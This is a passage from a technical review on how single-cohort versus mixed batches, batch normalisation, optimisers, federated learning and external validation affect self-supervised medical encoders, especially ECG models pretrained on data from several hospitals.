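Here x is the feature's value for one recording, μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance over the batch, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β. A recording's output therefore depends on the other recordings in its batch.

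If a deployed model normalised each ECG using the mean μ and variance σ² of the current batch, a patient's prediction would depend on which other patients' ECGs were in that batch. The finished model instead uses running averages of μ and σ² stored during training. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (Wu and Johnson, 2021) reviews the problems that arise when these stored values do not match the statistics of the training batches.

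Suppose that a feature has a mean of 0 at hospital A and 4 at hospital B, with a variance of 1 at each, and that γ is 1 and β is 0. A batch drawn equally from the two hospitals has a mean of 2 and a variance of 5, of which 1 comes from differences between patients within each hospital and 4 from the difference between hospitals. Normalisation moves the hospitals' means to (0 − 2)/√5 and (4 − 2)/√5, or −0.89 and +0.89. The mean and variance stored for use after training are also 2 and 5, so the trained model normalises the feature in the same way.

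In a single-cohort batch, μ is either 0 or 4, so normalisation shifts both hospitals' averages to 0 during training. The stored mean settles near 2, and the stored variance settles near 1 because no batch contains the difference between the hospitals. When the trained model is used, normalisation applies these stored values, so the hospitals' averages become about −2 and +2.

| Batches and stored values | A and B in training | A and B in use |
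|---|---|---|
| Mixed | −0.89 and +0.89 | −0.89 and +0.89 |
| Single-cohort, one set of stored values | 0 and 0 | −2 and +2 |
| Single-cohort, separate stored values for each hospital | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When each batch comes from a single cohort and the model has one set of stored normalisation values, the later layers receive inputs when the model is used that they never received in training. The gap between the hospitals is also more than twice as wide as with mixed batches.

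The harm depends on how far apart the hospitals' means are. If they were 0 and 0.4, single-cohort batches would give normalised means of −0.2 and +0.2 in use, almost exactly the same as mixed batches would. The inputs to later layers would then shift by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

The order of the batches also affects the stored values. By default, TensorFlow, the software used in the ECG study, keeps 99% of the stored value at each step and adds 1% of the current batch's value. If batches from A and B arrive in random order, the stored mean in the first example stays within about 0.14 of 2 most of the time. If training ended with 300 batches in a row from B, the mean would drift to 3.9.

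### Batch normalisation in the ECG encoder

Diamant and colleagues used an encoder with nine batch-normalisation layers covering 1,864 features. The layers' stored means and variances account for all 3,728 of the network's non-trainable parameters. Khattak and colleagues took their encoder from this design, so it probably has these layers too. They do not mention batch normalisation in their article or explain how they handled the stored values.

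If they used the standard settings, the mismatch would have put single-cohort batches at a disadvantage, because the finished encoder would have separated the cohorts. But heads trained in Boston transferred well to Brazil and Shanghai, so any mismatch was probably small. This is plausible because the team had already filtered the recordings and converted them to the same units and sampling rate. Mixed batches create no such mismatch between training and use, so it cannot explain why the mixed-batch encoder failed.

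Batch normalisation could still have helped the single-cohort encoder during training. It subtracts each cohort's own mean, which removes any constant difference between cohorts, so later layers learn to process all cohorts the same way. Some of the benefit may therefore come from normalisation rather than the negatives, although the single-cell method CONCORD worked without batch normalisation.

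The team could test this without new pretraining by recalculating the stored values for each cohort, running the ECGs through both encoders again and retraining the Boston heads. If the mixed-batch encoder then worked in Brazil, constant differences in its features would have caused much of the failure.

Wu and Johnson also describe a shortcut that batch normalisation can create in contrastive learning. When several graphics cards each normalise their own part of a batch, the embeddings can reveal which part a recording was in. If partners are always in the same part, the network can use this information to match partners without learning about the patient. Diamant's program puts all 1,024 ECGs into one batch. If a single card normalises them together, every candidate has the same μ and σ², so these values don't help the network identify the partner.

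### Three ways to avoid the mismatch

A developer can store separate values for each hospital, as in the last row of the table. The program then needs a record of which hospital each recording came from, and it has no stored values for a new hospital.

A new hospital can calculate its own normalisation values by running unlabelled data through the encoder, but it needs enough recordings for a stable average. With 16 patients, the estimated mean would typically be wrong by a quarter of a standard deviation.

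Both methods can remove real differences between patients. Suppose a feature rises by 0.1 with each year of age, nothing else affects it, and the Boston patients are on average ten years older than the Brazilian ones. If each cohort's own stored mean is subtracted, the feature averages 0 in both cohorts, and a head trained in Boston to predict age would overestimate ages in Brazil by ten years.

Layer normalisation calculates the mean and variance over all the features of one recording, and group normalisation calculates them over smaller groups of features. Neither uses the other recordings in the batch, so the calculation is the same in training and in use. However, neither removes differences between hospitals that affect only some features.

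These methods can also discard useful information about voltage. The first layer of Diamant's encoder multiplies the voltages by weights and adds no constant, so doubling every voltage doubles the layer's outputs. Layer normalisation directly after it would cancel the doubling. That would help if a machine recorded every voltage too low, but it would also hide the high voltages that suggest a thickened heart muscle.

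### Alternating between hospitals

Batch composition also affects the updates themselves. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the program calculates the gradient of the loss for one batch, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this with the next batch. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied the average result of one epoch over all possible orders of the same batches. They proved that it is close to a smooth descent on a modified loss:

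C + (η/4) ‖∇C‖² + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Cₖ − ∇C‖²

Here C is the average loss, Cₖ is the loss on batch k, m is the number of batches and η is the step size. The last term penalises differences between the batches' gradients. It is called implicit regularisation because it arises from taking finite steps and is not explicitly added to the loss.

Suppose the network has two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 2) at hospital A and (1, −2) at hospital B. Lowering the first parameter reduces the loss at both hospitals, but changing the second reduces it at one and raises it at the other. If we ignore differences between patients, every mixed batch has the gradient (1, 0), so the last term is zero. Each single-cohort batch differs from that average by 2 in the second parameter, a squared distance of 4, so the last term equals η. Single-cohort batches therefore favour parameters for which the hospitals' gradients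 agree.

In contrastive learning, C also changes with the type of batch, because the negatives differ. The formula still applies to each type separately, since the proof only needs C to be the average of the batch losses.

A more serious limitation is that the proof requires mη to be small. The ECG pool fills about 2,400 batches per epoch and the initial step size was 0.1, so mη started at about 240. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that terms left out of the formula may matter at practical step sizes. They also note that the penalty does not change which parameters are best if a network can fit every training example perfectly.

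### Gradient matching

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, reward agreement between sources directly. For S sources with gradients G₁ to G_S, they minimise

L − γ × [2 / (S(S − 1))] Σ Gᵢ·Gⱼ

where L is the average loss, γ sets the strength of the reward, and the sum runs over all pairs of sources. In the example, the product is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2), or −3. A step of 0.1 against A's gradient would lower the loss at A by about 0.5 and raise it at B by about 0.3.

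Calculating the gradient of this product takes a lot of computation, so Shi and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called Fish. Fish copies the network and trains the copy on one batch from each source in random order. It then moves the original network part of the way towards the copy.

This works because the second gradient depends on the first step. After a step of size α on a batch from A, the gradient at B is approximately G_B − αH_B G_A, where H_B describes how B's gradient changes with the parameters. Averaged over both orders, the two steps move the parameters by

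−α(G_A + G_B) + (α²/2) ∇(G_A·G_B).

The first part lowers the loss at both hospitals, and the second increases the agreement between the two hospitals' gradients. If the original network moved all the way to the copy, Fish would be ordinary training with single-source batches. Training on mixed batches produces a similar second part, but this one increases agreement between random groups of patients, not specifically between hospitals.

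Shi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an artificial dataset. Half the examples are negative and have no features. Another 40% are positive and have two features, one shared by all sources and one specific to their own source. The remaining 10% have only the shared feature, and 70% of them are negative. Ordinary training on two sources reached 97% accuracy on those sources but 57% on a third, because it relied on the source-specific features. Fish reached 93% on all three.

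These models were trained with labels, and the dataset was built so that the shared feature would work better at a new source. In larger tests, Shi and colleagues confirmed that agreement between sources increased with Fish and decreased with ordinary training. They also note that ordinary training often matches or beats methods designed for new sources.

*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) compares several methods that apply the same idea more crudely. One of them, AND-mask, sets part of a gradient to zero if most other sources disagree about its sign. In the two-hospital example, AND-mask would update only the first parameter.

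### Why the formulas may not hold for Adam

Khattak's team used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each parameter. It divides a running average of recent gradients, g, by the square root of a running average of their squares, v:

θ ← θ − η g/√v

With the usual settings, each new gradient contributes 10% to the running average g. Each update therefore combines gradients from roughly the last ten batches, which usually come from several hospitals even if each batch comes from only one.

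Adam's division by √v also has an effect that is missing from the SGD formula. Suppose a parameter's gradient alternates between 2.1 at one hospital and −1.9 at the other. The average gradient is 0.1 and √v is about 2, so the average step is 0.05η. With mixed batches, the gradient would be 0.1 every time, √v would be 0.1 and the step would be η, or 20 times as large. With single-cohort batches, Adam therefore slows learning for parameters whose gradients differ between hospitals. In practice the contrast would be smaller, because differences between patients also increase √v in mixed batches.

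*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends Smith and colleagues' type of analysis to Adam. It also cites a proof that Adam follows a path close to that of a method using only the sign of each gradient, which would make the size of a disagreement less important. The SGD formula is therefore a reason to expect some effect from alternating between hospitals, but it cannot predict how large the effect is in the ECG study.

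### Separating the effects

Khattak and colleagues compared the first two designs in this table, which differ in all three respects. Testing the other two would show which difference matters.

| Design | Negatives | Normalisation | Each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed batches | All cohorts | All cohorts | All cohorts |
| Single-cohort batches | Same cohort | Same cohort | One cohort |
| Mixed batches, ignoring negatives from other cohorts | Same cohort | All cohorts | All cohorts |
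| One batch from each cohort, averaging their gradients before updating | Same cohort | Same cohort | All cohorts |

If the third design transferred as well as single-cohort batches, the choice of negatives would be enough to explain the ECG result. If only the fourth design did, normalisation would matter too. If neither did, the benefit would depend on alternating between cohorts. The third design would need larger batches to keep the same number of negatives.

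### Reconstruction and forecasting

In masked reconstruction, the program hides parts of a recording and the network fills them in. Forecasting hides the future instead. The loss that Jagd and colleagues used for intensive-care records can describe both:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is patient i's true record, x̂ᵢ is the network's prediction, and Mᵢ selects the values included in the loss (in forecasting, the later measurements that staff took). Each term involves only one patient, so that patient's loss is the same whatever else is in the batch.

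A model can still lower this loss by recognising the hospital. Suppose average blood pressure is 80 at one hospital and 90 at another of the same size. Predicting each hospital's average instead of the overall average of 85 reduces the mean squared error by 25. The gain would be smaller if the model could already infer the difference from a patient's earlier measurements. Single-cohort batches remove the contrastive loss's reward for telling cohorts apart, but not this reward for recognising the hospital.

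Batch composition can still affect these methods through the updates, and through batch normalisation if the network uses it. Al-Masud and Strodthoff compared five pretraining methods for ECGs, and all of their encoders began with four convolutional layers that used batch normalisation.

Two of the five methods, data2vec and JEPA, predict the embeddings of hidden parts of a recording instead of the voltages, and their losses do not involve other patients. A third, contrastive predictive coding, uses negatives but takes them from the same recording. The candidates all come from the same patient, hospital and machine, so recognising any of these does not help to rule out a negative.

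Contrastive predictive coding gave the best results overall and tended to do best even on tasks such as predicting patient characteristics. An encoder can evidently retain information that does not help it rule out negatives, so one trained on single-cohort batches could also retain hospital information.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation trains a network, the student, to match the output of a teacher, whose parameters are a running average of the student's. Each receives a different altered copy of the same image and outputs probabilities over a large set of categories with no assigned meaning. There are no negatives, so student and teacher could agree perfectly by giving every image the same output. DINOv2, an image-pretraining method that Meta released in 2023, prevents this in two ways that both involve the other images in the batch.

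One route is centring, which adjusts the teacher's outputs so that a batch's images are spread roughly evenly over the categories. If there are only two categories and half the batch comes from each of two hospitals, the network can do this by putting hospital A's images in one category and hospital B's in the other. In a single-cohort batch, it has to divide one hospital's patients between the categories, so single-cohort batches would discourage sorting images by hospital, much as they do in contrastive learning.

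The effect of batch composition depends on the version of centring. The original DINO subtracts a running average of the teacher's outputs over many batches. The categories therefore need to balance only across those batches, not within each one, so the network could still assign one category to each hospital.

DINOv2 also has a spreading term, which penalises embeddings that are very close to their nearest neighbour in the batch:

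−(1/n) Σᵢ ln dᵢ

where n is the number of images and dᵢ is the distance from image i to its nearest neighbour. Suppose each hospital has four patients, spaced 90° apart on a circle. If similar patients at the two hospitals are only 5° apart, the term is 2.44 in a mixed batch. If one hospital's embeddings move into the gaps between the other's, it falls to 0.27. Mixed batches therefore reward separating similar patients from different hospitals. In a single-cohort batch, the term is −0.35 in both cases. DINOv2 gives this term a small weight and calculates it separately on each graphics card, so the mixture of hospitals on each card matters more than the mixture in the whole batch.

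UNI, Virchow2 and Phikon-v2 are three of the pathology encoders whose embeddings almost always revealed the medical centre. All three were pretrained with versions of DINOv2, which does not use a contrastive loss. Hospital information can therefore enter embeddings without such a loss, but this does not show whether batch composition contributed.

There is no direct evidence on how batch composition affects these ECG and intensive-care methods. Al-Masud and Strodthoff, and Jagd and colleagues, pretrained on pooled data but did not compare mixed with single-cohort batches. Khattak and colleagues tested only contrastive learning. The formulas suggest that single-cohort batches would help less with reconstruction and forecasting than with contrastive learning, because recognising the hospital would still reduce the reconstruction or forecasting loss.

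## Constructing the batches: what counts as a cohort, sampling rates and small hospitals

To use single-cohort batches, a developer changes only the sampler, the part of the training program that chooses the recordings for each batch. The developer has to decide what counts as a cohort, how often to draw from each one, and what to do with hospitals that have few patients.

### The sampler

These steps follow the procedure that Khattak and colleagues used, with 512 patients per batch:

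1. Keep the patients with at least two recordings, and sort them by cohort.
2. For each patient, draw two recordings at random.
3. Within each cohort, shuffle the patients and divide them into batches of 512.
4. Drop any incomplete batch.
5. Combine the batches from all cohorts and shuffle their order.
6. Train on every batch once, then return to step 2 for the next epoch.

Khattak and colleagues do not explain how they handled incomplete batches, so step 4 is only one option. It leaves just 676 of the 1.2 million patients out of each epoch, and the shuffling in step 3 changes which ones. Each patient appears only once in a batch, so a patient's other recordings do not act as negatives, though this could happen in a mixed batch if someone attended two of the hospitals under different patient numbers.

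### How often to draw from each cohort

This procedure samples every patient once per epoch, so large cohorts fill more batches. The alternative is to give each cohort the same number of batches. The table compares the two methods for the ECG pool. "Uses" is the average number of times the program draws each recording in 200 epochs.

| Cohort | Batches, one turn per patient | Uses | Batches, equal cohorts | Turns per patient | Uses |
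|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 248 | 46 | 598 | 2.41 | 111 |
| Nashville | 492 | 71 | 598 | 1.21 | 87 |
| Shanghai | 822 | 108 | 598 | 0.73 | 78 |
| CODE | 829 | 151 | 598 | 0.72 | 109 |

If the program draws every patient equally often, Shanghai and CODE supply 69% of the updates. If it draws from every cohort equally often, it draws each Boston patient about 3.3 times as often as each Brazilian patient. Boston patients have more ECGs each, so the program still uses individual recordings from the two cohorts about equally often. A patient with nine ECGs also has 36 different pairs, compared with three pairs for a patient with three ECGs, so extra draws of Boston patients provide more new pairs than extra draws of Brazilian patients would.

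Equal sampling works poorly when one cohort is very small. If a hospital with 2,000 patients joined the pool, each of its patients would be sampled more than 120 times per epoch, and the encoder could memorise them. A compromise is to make each cohort's share proportional to the square root of its number of patients. Each patient at the small hospital would then be sampled about 12 times per epoch, and each Boston patient would be sampled 1.8 times as often as each Brazilian patient. Khattak's team did not compare sampling rates, so the choice depends on these arguments and on which patients the model is for.

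### Hospital, device, software version or period

Grouping patients in a batch by a shared attribute removes the training reward for recognising that attribute. This is useful when the attribute is the traces a machine leaves in its data, but harmful when it is related to disease.

The hospital is a good default cohort, because its name is nearly always available and it covers many technical differences at once. Splitting a hospital by device makes sense if the encoder separates the devices, as the mixed-batch encoder did in CODE. But the single-cohort batches in the ECG study combined CODE's two device types, and the heads trained in Boston still worked in Brazil. Splitting by device is also risky when staff choose the machine according to the patient's condition. If portable machines record mainly the sickest inpatients, single-device batches do less to train the encoder to recognise severe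 illness.

Patients recorded on both devices are especially useful because they allow the loss to penalise device information, rather than just not reward it. The sampler can draw each patient's two recordings first and then group patients by whether both recordings come from device A, both from device B, or one from each. In the mixed group, an encoder that represents the device makes a recording's partner look less similar and half of the negatives look more similar, which raises the loss. Suppose the patient parts of the embeddings match perfectly for partners and are unrelated for negatives, the device parts point in opposite directions for the two devices, and the temperature is 0.1. Using a tenth of the embedding for the device then raises the loss by 0.38 in the mixed group, but by only 0.07 in a batch from one device.

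The same applies to software versions and periods. If a hospital replaced its machines in 2015, pairs from before and after that year train the encoder to ignore the change. A sampler that took both recordings from the same period would exclude those pairs.

Every extra attribute also makes the groups smaller. Two devices, three software versions and five periods would divide Boston's patients into 30 groups averaging about 4,200 patients, or eight full batches each. A smaller hospital would not have enough patients to fill batches this way.

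### Recordings without a source label

Some archives do not record where their data came from, and a method in *Learning the Unlearned* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) could help with these. They train a first encoder in the ordinary way, sort its embeddings into clusters, and train a second encoder with negatives only from the same cluster. If the first encoder relied on an easy feature, items in a cluster tend to share it, so the second encoder has to learn something else to tell them apart. Further stages repeat the process.

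They tested this on photographs of objects, each combined with a handwritten digit. An ordinary contrastive encoder recognised 98% of the digits but only 29% of the objects. After three stages with five clusters each, the figures were 99% and 87%. With two clusters per stage, the encoders did not learn the objects until the fifth stage, so the first clusters do not necessarily capture the feature that causes the problem.

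To keep enough examples in each cluster to fill a batch, Zhang and colleagues require

K^N ≤ M/b

where K is the number of clusters per stage, N the number of stages, M the number of training examples and b the batch size. The ECG pool has about 2,390 batches of patients, so five clusters would allow up to four stages.

None of these studies tried the method on hospital data, but the mixed-batch ECG encoder separated cohorts and devices so clearly that clustering its embeddings might well identify both. The clusters could also follow age or disease, so a developer should check them against the true source of at least some recordings. Zhang and colleagues join the embeddings from all stages to preserve what each encoder learned. With hospital data it would be better to leave out the first encoder's embeddings, since they contain the information that the later stages are meant to avoid.

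### Hospitals too small to fill a batch

A hospital with 300 suitable patients cannot fill a batch of 512. It could use batches of 64, but this makes the task easier. An encoder that recognises features shared by one patient in 16 narrows the candidates to four in a batch of 64 and to 32 in a batch of 512, so training with the smaller batches does less to make it learn finer details. The smaller batches should also be given less weight, because if all batches count equally, each patient in a batch of 64 counts eight times as much as a patient in a full batch.

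Small batches can work if the negatives are hard enough. *Breaking the Batch Barrier (B3) of Contrastive Learning via Smart Batch Mining* (2025) describes a method that fills each batch with similar examples from across the training data. With batches of 64, it achieved the best results at the time for image-text embedding models with about two billion parameters. Another option is to store embeddings from earlier batches and reuse them as negatives, as the contrastive method MoCo does. With a separate store for each cohort, a batch of 64 could draw negatives from all 300 patients.

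Combining small hospitals into one cohort brings back the problem that single-cohort batches are meant to solve. In a batch drawn equally from ten hospitals, recognising the hospital can lower the loss by ln 10, or 2.30, compared with 1.29 in the ECG pool. Combining them is reasonable only if a site probe can hardly distinguish their recordings. Otherwise it is simplest to leave a small hospital out of pretraining. A hospital with 300 patients would make up about 0.02% of the ECG pool, and in the ECG study the Boston heads worked well on both unseen cohorts.

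### Variety among the negatives

A developer can also combine single-cohort and mixed batches to keep some comparisons between hospitals. Teams outside medicine use similar compromises. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (2023), which trains robots to follow spoken or written instructions, takes half of each batch of 256 from random scenes and the other half from recordings stored together, many of which share a scene. With random scenes alone, the model could have told tasks apart just by the objects present. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) mixes all types of data in each batch during the first stage of training and uses a single dataset for each small batch in the second.

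The way hospitals are mixed within batches matters. With four equal cohorts, recognising the cohort lowers the loss by 1.39 in a fully mixed batch.

| Design | Average saving from recognising the cohort |
|---|---|
| Half of each batch from one cohort, half from all four | 1.07 |
| 95% of each batch from one cohort, 5% from the other three | 0.25 |
| One batch in 20 fully mixed, the rest single-cohort | 0.07 |

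The half-and-half design keeps most of the reward for recognising the cohort. The 95% design, which puts a few outside patients in every batch, also creates a surprisingly large reward, because recognising the cohort narrows each outsider's candidates to about nine. Occasional mixed batches create a smaller reward, but they also compare fewer pairs of patients across cohorts (4%, against 10% in the 95% design).

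Starting with mixed batches and switching to single-cohort batches later is riskier for hospital data than for text. Merrick notes that single-source batches brought no benefit in the first few hundred steps of text training, so mixing at first loses little there. But an encoder trained on hospital data could learn to recognise hospitals in that stage, and single-cohort batches would then do little to reverse this.

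Negatives can also be too similar. Yang, Huang and colleagues (*BatchSampler*, 2023) found that filling batches with nearest neighbours puts many items of the same class together, and the loss then pushes them apart. Their sampler picks some random candidates for each item, links the item to the most similar of them, and fills a batch by following the links. The batches are almost random when there are few candidates and approach nearest-neighbour batches as the number of candidates grows. Running this sampler within each cohort would let a developer adjust the difficulty of the negatives without mixing hospitals.

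### Federated learning

In federated learning, hospitals train a model together without sharing their recordings. A server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains its copy on local data. The server then averages the copies' parameters and sends the result back for another round. Unless the hospitals exchange more than model parameters, every batch must come from a single cohort. Several research teams consider this a handicap, which seems to contradict the ECG result.

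Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Contrastive Learning for Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*, argue that each client's data has too little variety for contrastive learning. In their method, clients exchange embeddings to use as extra negatives. They tested it on heart MRI scans, scoring the overlap between a model's outlines of heart structures and the correct ones from 0 to 1. With one labelled patient per client, the score was 0.280 without pretraining, 0.288 with ordinary federated contrastive learning and 0.506 with their method.

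This large gain is weak evidence about hospital information, because the ten clients were random groups of ten patients from a single dataset, so there were no differences between hospitals to learn. The method also pairs images of the same part of the heart from different clients as positives, which may account for much of the gain, since FedCA, an earlier method that also shares embeddings, scored only 0.280.

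Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) also studied skin disease, in *Federated Contrastive Learning and Masked Autoencoder for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis*. Seven clients each held part of one large dataset, and three held small datasets of 216 to 618 images. With 10% of the labels, average recall (the share of each disease's cases that the model found) was 44.7% with local negatives, 47.5% with negatives from other clients added, and 48.0% with local negatives removed.

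The last design is the opposite of a single-cohort batch. The team chose it because each client represents one patient's phone, so images from the same client may show the same patient and should not be pushed apart. *Decentralized Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) makes a similar argument about clients that hold only a few kinds of image. Neither concern applies strongly to a hospital with 127,000 patients, each of whom appears at most once per batch. The skin study also trained and tested its classifiers on the same clients that supplied the pretraining images, so it could not have detected a failure like the one in Brazil.

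Exchanging embeddings may also raise privacy concerns, so some methods share only summaries. In *FedSC* (2024), clients share matrices of correlations between features. In *Federated Contrastive Learning for Decentralized Unlabeled Medical Images* (Dong and Voiculescu, 2021), each client shares the mean and covariance of its embeddings, which the other clients use to generate artificial negatives. The clients held images from three real chest X-ray datasets, which makes this the closest test to the hospital problem. Dong and Voiculescu then trained a linear classifier on half of a separate COVID-19 dataset and tested it on the other half. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

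| Pretraining data | Local negatives | Full method | Pooled data, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six clients of equal size | 94.60 | 95.11 | 92.80 |
| Two healthy clients, one with disease, 5,000 images each | 93.30 | 94.38 | 95.78 |
| Two healthy clients, one with disease, 10,000 images each | 95.25 | 96.02 | 94.82 |

With equal clients, federated training with only local negatives beat ordinary training on the pooled images by 1.8 points. This agrees with the ECG result, although averaging several networks may also have helped. When disease was confined to one client, pooling did better with 5,000 images per client but worse with 10,000, and Dong and Voiculescu don't explain why.

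Louizos, Reisser and Korzhenkov (2024), in *A Mutual Information Perspective on Federated Contrastive Learning*, offer a theory of when local negatives are a handicap. Let A and B be the embeddings of two altered copies of an image, and s the client it came from. Then

I(A;B) = I(A;B|s) + I(A;s) − I(A;s|B).

Local negatives train the encoder only on the first term on the right. The other two terms concern how much the embeddings reveal about the client. When either copy identifies the client perfectly, they together reduce to the entropy of s, which is the same reward for recognising the cohort that a mixed batch gives. To restore these terms without sharing images, the team adds a loss that rewards the encoder when a classifier can identify the client, whereas adversarial training would penalise it.

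They tested both versions on small photographs from CIFAR-10, divided among 100 clients, and on CIFAR-100, which has more classes, divided among 500.

| Difference between clients | CIFAR-10, local / with client loss | CIFAR-100, local / with client loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of classes | 79.4% / 85.0% | 42.2% / 48.5% |
| Rotation of the images | 74.3% / 73.8% | 41.2% / 39.5% |
| Both | 71.0% / 74.8% | 38.1% / 43.1% |

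Recognising which client the data came from helped when clients held different kinds of object, because the objects were then the only way to tell the clients apart. It hurt slightly when clients differed only in rotation, which is unrelated to the class.

The last row is weak evidence for using mixed batches with hospitals, even though hospitals differ in both patients and machines. A patient's disease is usually a much weaker clue to the hospital than an object's class is to the client in these experiments. In the earlier example, where 30% of patients at one hospital and 3% at another had pneumonia, knowing who has pneumonia provides only 0.08 of the 0.69 nats needed to identify the hospital. The encoder can get the rest from the machine. Louizos and colleagues also trained their linear classifiers on labels from all the clients, whereas the failure in Brazil and Shanghai occurred with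 labels from Boston alone.

Federated training has a further disadvantage that pooled single-cohort training avoids by training only one network. Between rounds, each client's copy of the network can develop its own arrangement of embeddings, and averaging copies with different arrangements makes the shared model worse, as Wu and colleagues point out in the heart study. Averaging more often can reduce the problem but requires more communication between the hospitals and the server.

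## Testing a pretrained model on outside cohorts

In the ECG study, the mixed-batch encoder's failure appeared in Brazil and Shanghai but not in Boston. External validation is meant to catch such failures by testing a finished model on patients from a source not used to develop it. For a pretrained model, the developer has to check separately whether the source was used to develop the encoder and whether it was used to develop the prediction head.

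### Four ways to choose the test patients

The weakest design is a random split, in which the developer sets aside some patients from the training hospitals and tests on them. These patients share machines, staff and disease rates with the training patients, so a shortcut works as well in the test as it did in training. The score estimates how the model would do on more patients from the same hospitals in the same years.

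A stronger design is to train on recordings up to a certain date and test on later ones from the same hospital. This can expose problems caused by new machines, software or treatments, although most of the hospital's equipment and practices usually stay the same. Returning patients appear in both periods unless the developer removes them. The cut-off date must also apply to pretraining, because an encoder pretrained on the whole archive has already learned from the later recordings.

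In leave-one-hospital-out testing, the developer trains on all the hospitals except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each hospital. The results show how much performance varies between hospitals. Pretraining makes this slow, because each omitted hospital needs its own encoder. The four cohorts in the ECG pool would need four pretraining runs of up to a week each on the graphics card that Khattak's team used. A developer could save time by pretraining once on all the hospitals and retraining only the head, but every test hospital would then be a seen cohort.

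The strongest design tests the model on a cohort that played no part in training the encoder or the head, or in choosing settings. A hospital that buys a finished model is in the same situation. The result still depends on the hospital, because one with the same machines and similar patients as the training hospitals is an easier test than one on another continent.

### Outside data for the encoder, the head or both

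The ECG study includes all four combinations of old and new data. Each row of this table uses the encoder pretrained on data from Boston, Nashville, Shanghai and the Brazilian CODE cohort.

| Head trained on | Tested on | New to | Question the test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | Neither | Does the model work on more Boston patients? |
| Boston | CODE | Head only | Does it work at a hospital that supplied recordings but no labels? |
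| UK Biobank | UK Biobank | Encoder only | Is the encoder useful to a newcomer with its own labels? |
| Boston | UK Biobank | Both | Can a newcomer use the finished model unchanged? |

CODE is therefore internal for the encoder and external for the head. Calling it an external cohort is correct for the head, but a result on CODE does not answer the question in the last row. Fine-tuning removes the third combination, in which a cohort is external for the encoder and internal for the head, because the encoder then learns from the same labelled recordings as the head.

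In many benchmarks, the test collection is new to the encoder but not to the classifier. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2025) compared eight pretraining methods on 11 public collections of small medical images, including blood cells, colon tissue and chest X-rays. They pretrained an encoder on one collection, froze it, and trained a new linear classifier on each of the other ten. This tests whether features learned from one kind of image are useful for another, but it cannot detect a failure like the one in Brazil, because each classifier learns from the collection it is tested on.

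Bundele and colleagues also pooled three collections of organ images, and pretraining on the pool beat pretraining on any one of them. However, all three consist of slices from the same set of CT scans, cut in different directions, so the result is weak evidence about pooling data from different hospitals.

In *Benchmarking ECG Foundational Models*, Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025) tested eight pretrained ECG models on 26 tasks from 12 public datasets. They trained a new head on each dataset, and in the main comparison they also fine-tuned the encoder. The models differed in how many of the test datasets had been part of their pretraining. Nine of the datasets are for adult ECG interpretation. HuBERT-ECG had been pretrained on data from all nine, ECG-FM on data from six, and ECGFounder and ECG-CPC on data from none.

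Exposure to the test datasets during pretraining did not determine the ranking. ECGFounder and ECG-CPC were among the three best models for adult ECGs and often beat a strong network trained from scratch, while HuBERT-ECG generally did not. ECG-FM came fourth and did poorly on three datasets that were in its pretraining data. The models also differed in design and amount of pretraining data, so exposure may still have raised some scores. Al-Masud and Strodthoff later found that exposure did benefit one ECG model.

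Datasets with different names can also come from the same hospital. MIMIC-IV and the Boston cohort in the ECG study both come from Beth Israel Deaconess, so neither is an outside test for an encoder pretrained on the other. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Zheng, 2026) points out that reporting standards such as TRIPOD+AI require developers to specify the population on which they developed a prediction model. A pretrained model has two such populations, one for the encoder and one for the head, and readers need to know both to place a result in the table.

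### How far performance falls

The best-known figures come from models trained with labels. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms tested on outside data. Performance fell for 81% of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 49% and by at least 0.10 for 24%.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that the software company Epic had developed on records from 2013 to 2015 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUROC was 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed two thirds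 of those with sepsis. Both the hospital and the period had changed, so the test cannot separate their effects.

Self-supervised models can still generalise poorly to patients outside the pretraining cohort. Khattak and colleagues cite a 2025 *NEJM AI* paper by Xiong and colleagues, in which a retinal-image model pretrained on British patients transferred poorly to Chinese cohorts.

Some recent ECG models have lost very little performance on outside cohorts. In *Foundation models for generalizable electrocardiogram interpretation*, Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2025) pretrained DeepECG-SSL on ECGs from the Montreal Heart Institute, CODE and MIMIC-IV, then fine-tuned it on Montreal labels to recognise 77 diagnoses. Its AUROC was 0.990 in Montreal, 0.981 on outside public datasets and 0.983 at other hospitals. A model trained only with labels performed about as well (0.992, 0.980 and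 0.983).

These scores look better partly because of how the team calculated them. They joined all the diagnoses into one list before computing the AUROC, so a model can raise its score just by assigning higher risks to common diagnoses. Suppose there were only two diagnoses, one affecting 30% of patients and the other 3%. A model that ignored the ECG and gave every patient those two risks would have an AUROC of 0.74, by the same arithmetic as for the two hospitals with different pneumonia rates. A high overall score can therefore hide a large fall for a single diagnosis. Al-Masud and colleagues avoid this by calculating an AUROC for each diagnosis and averaging the results.

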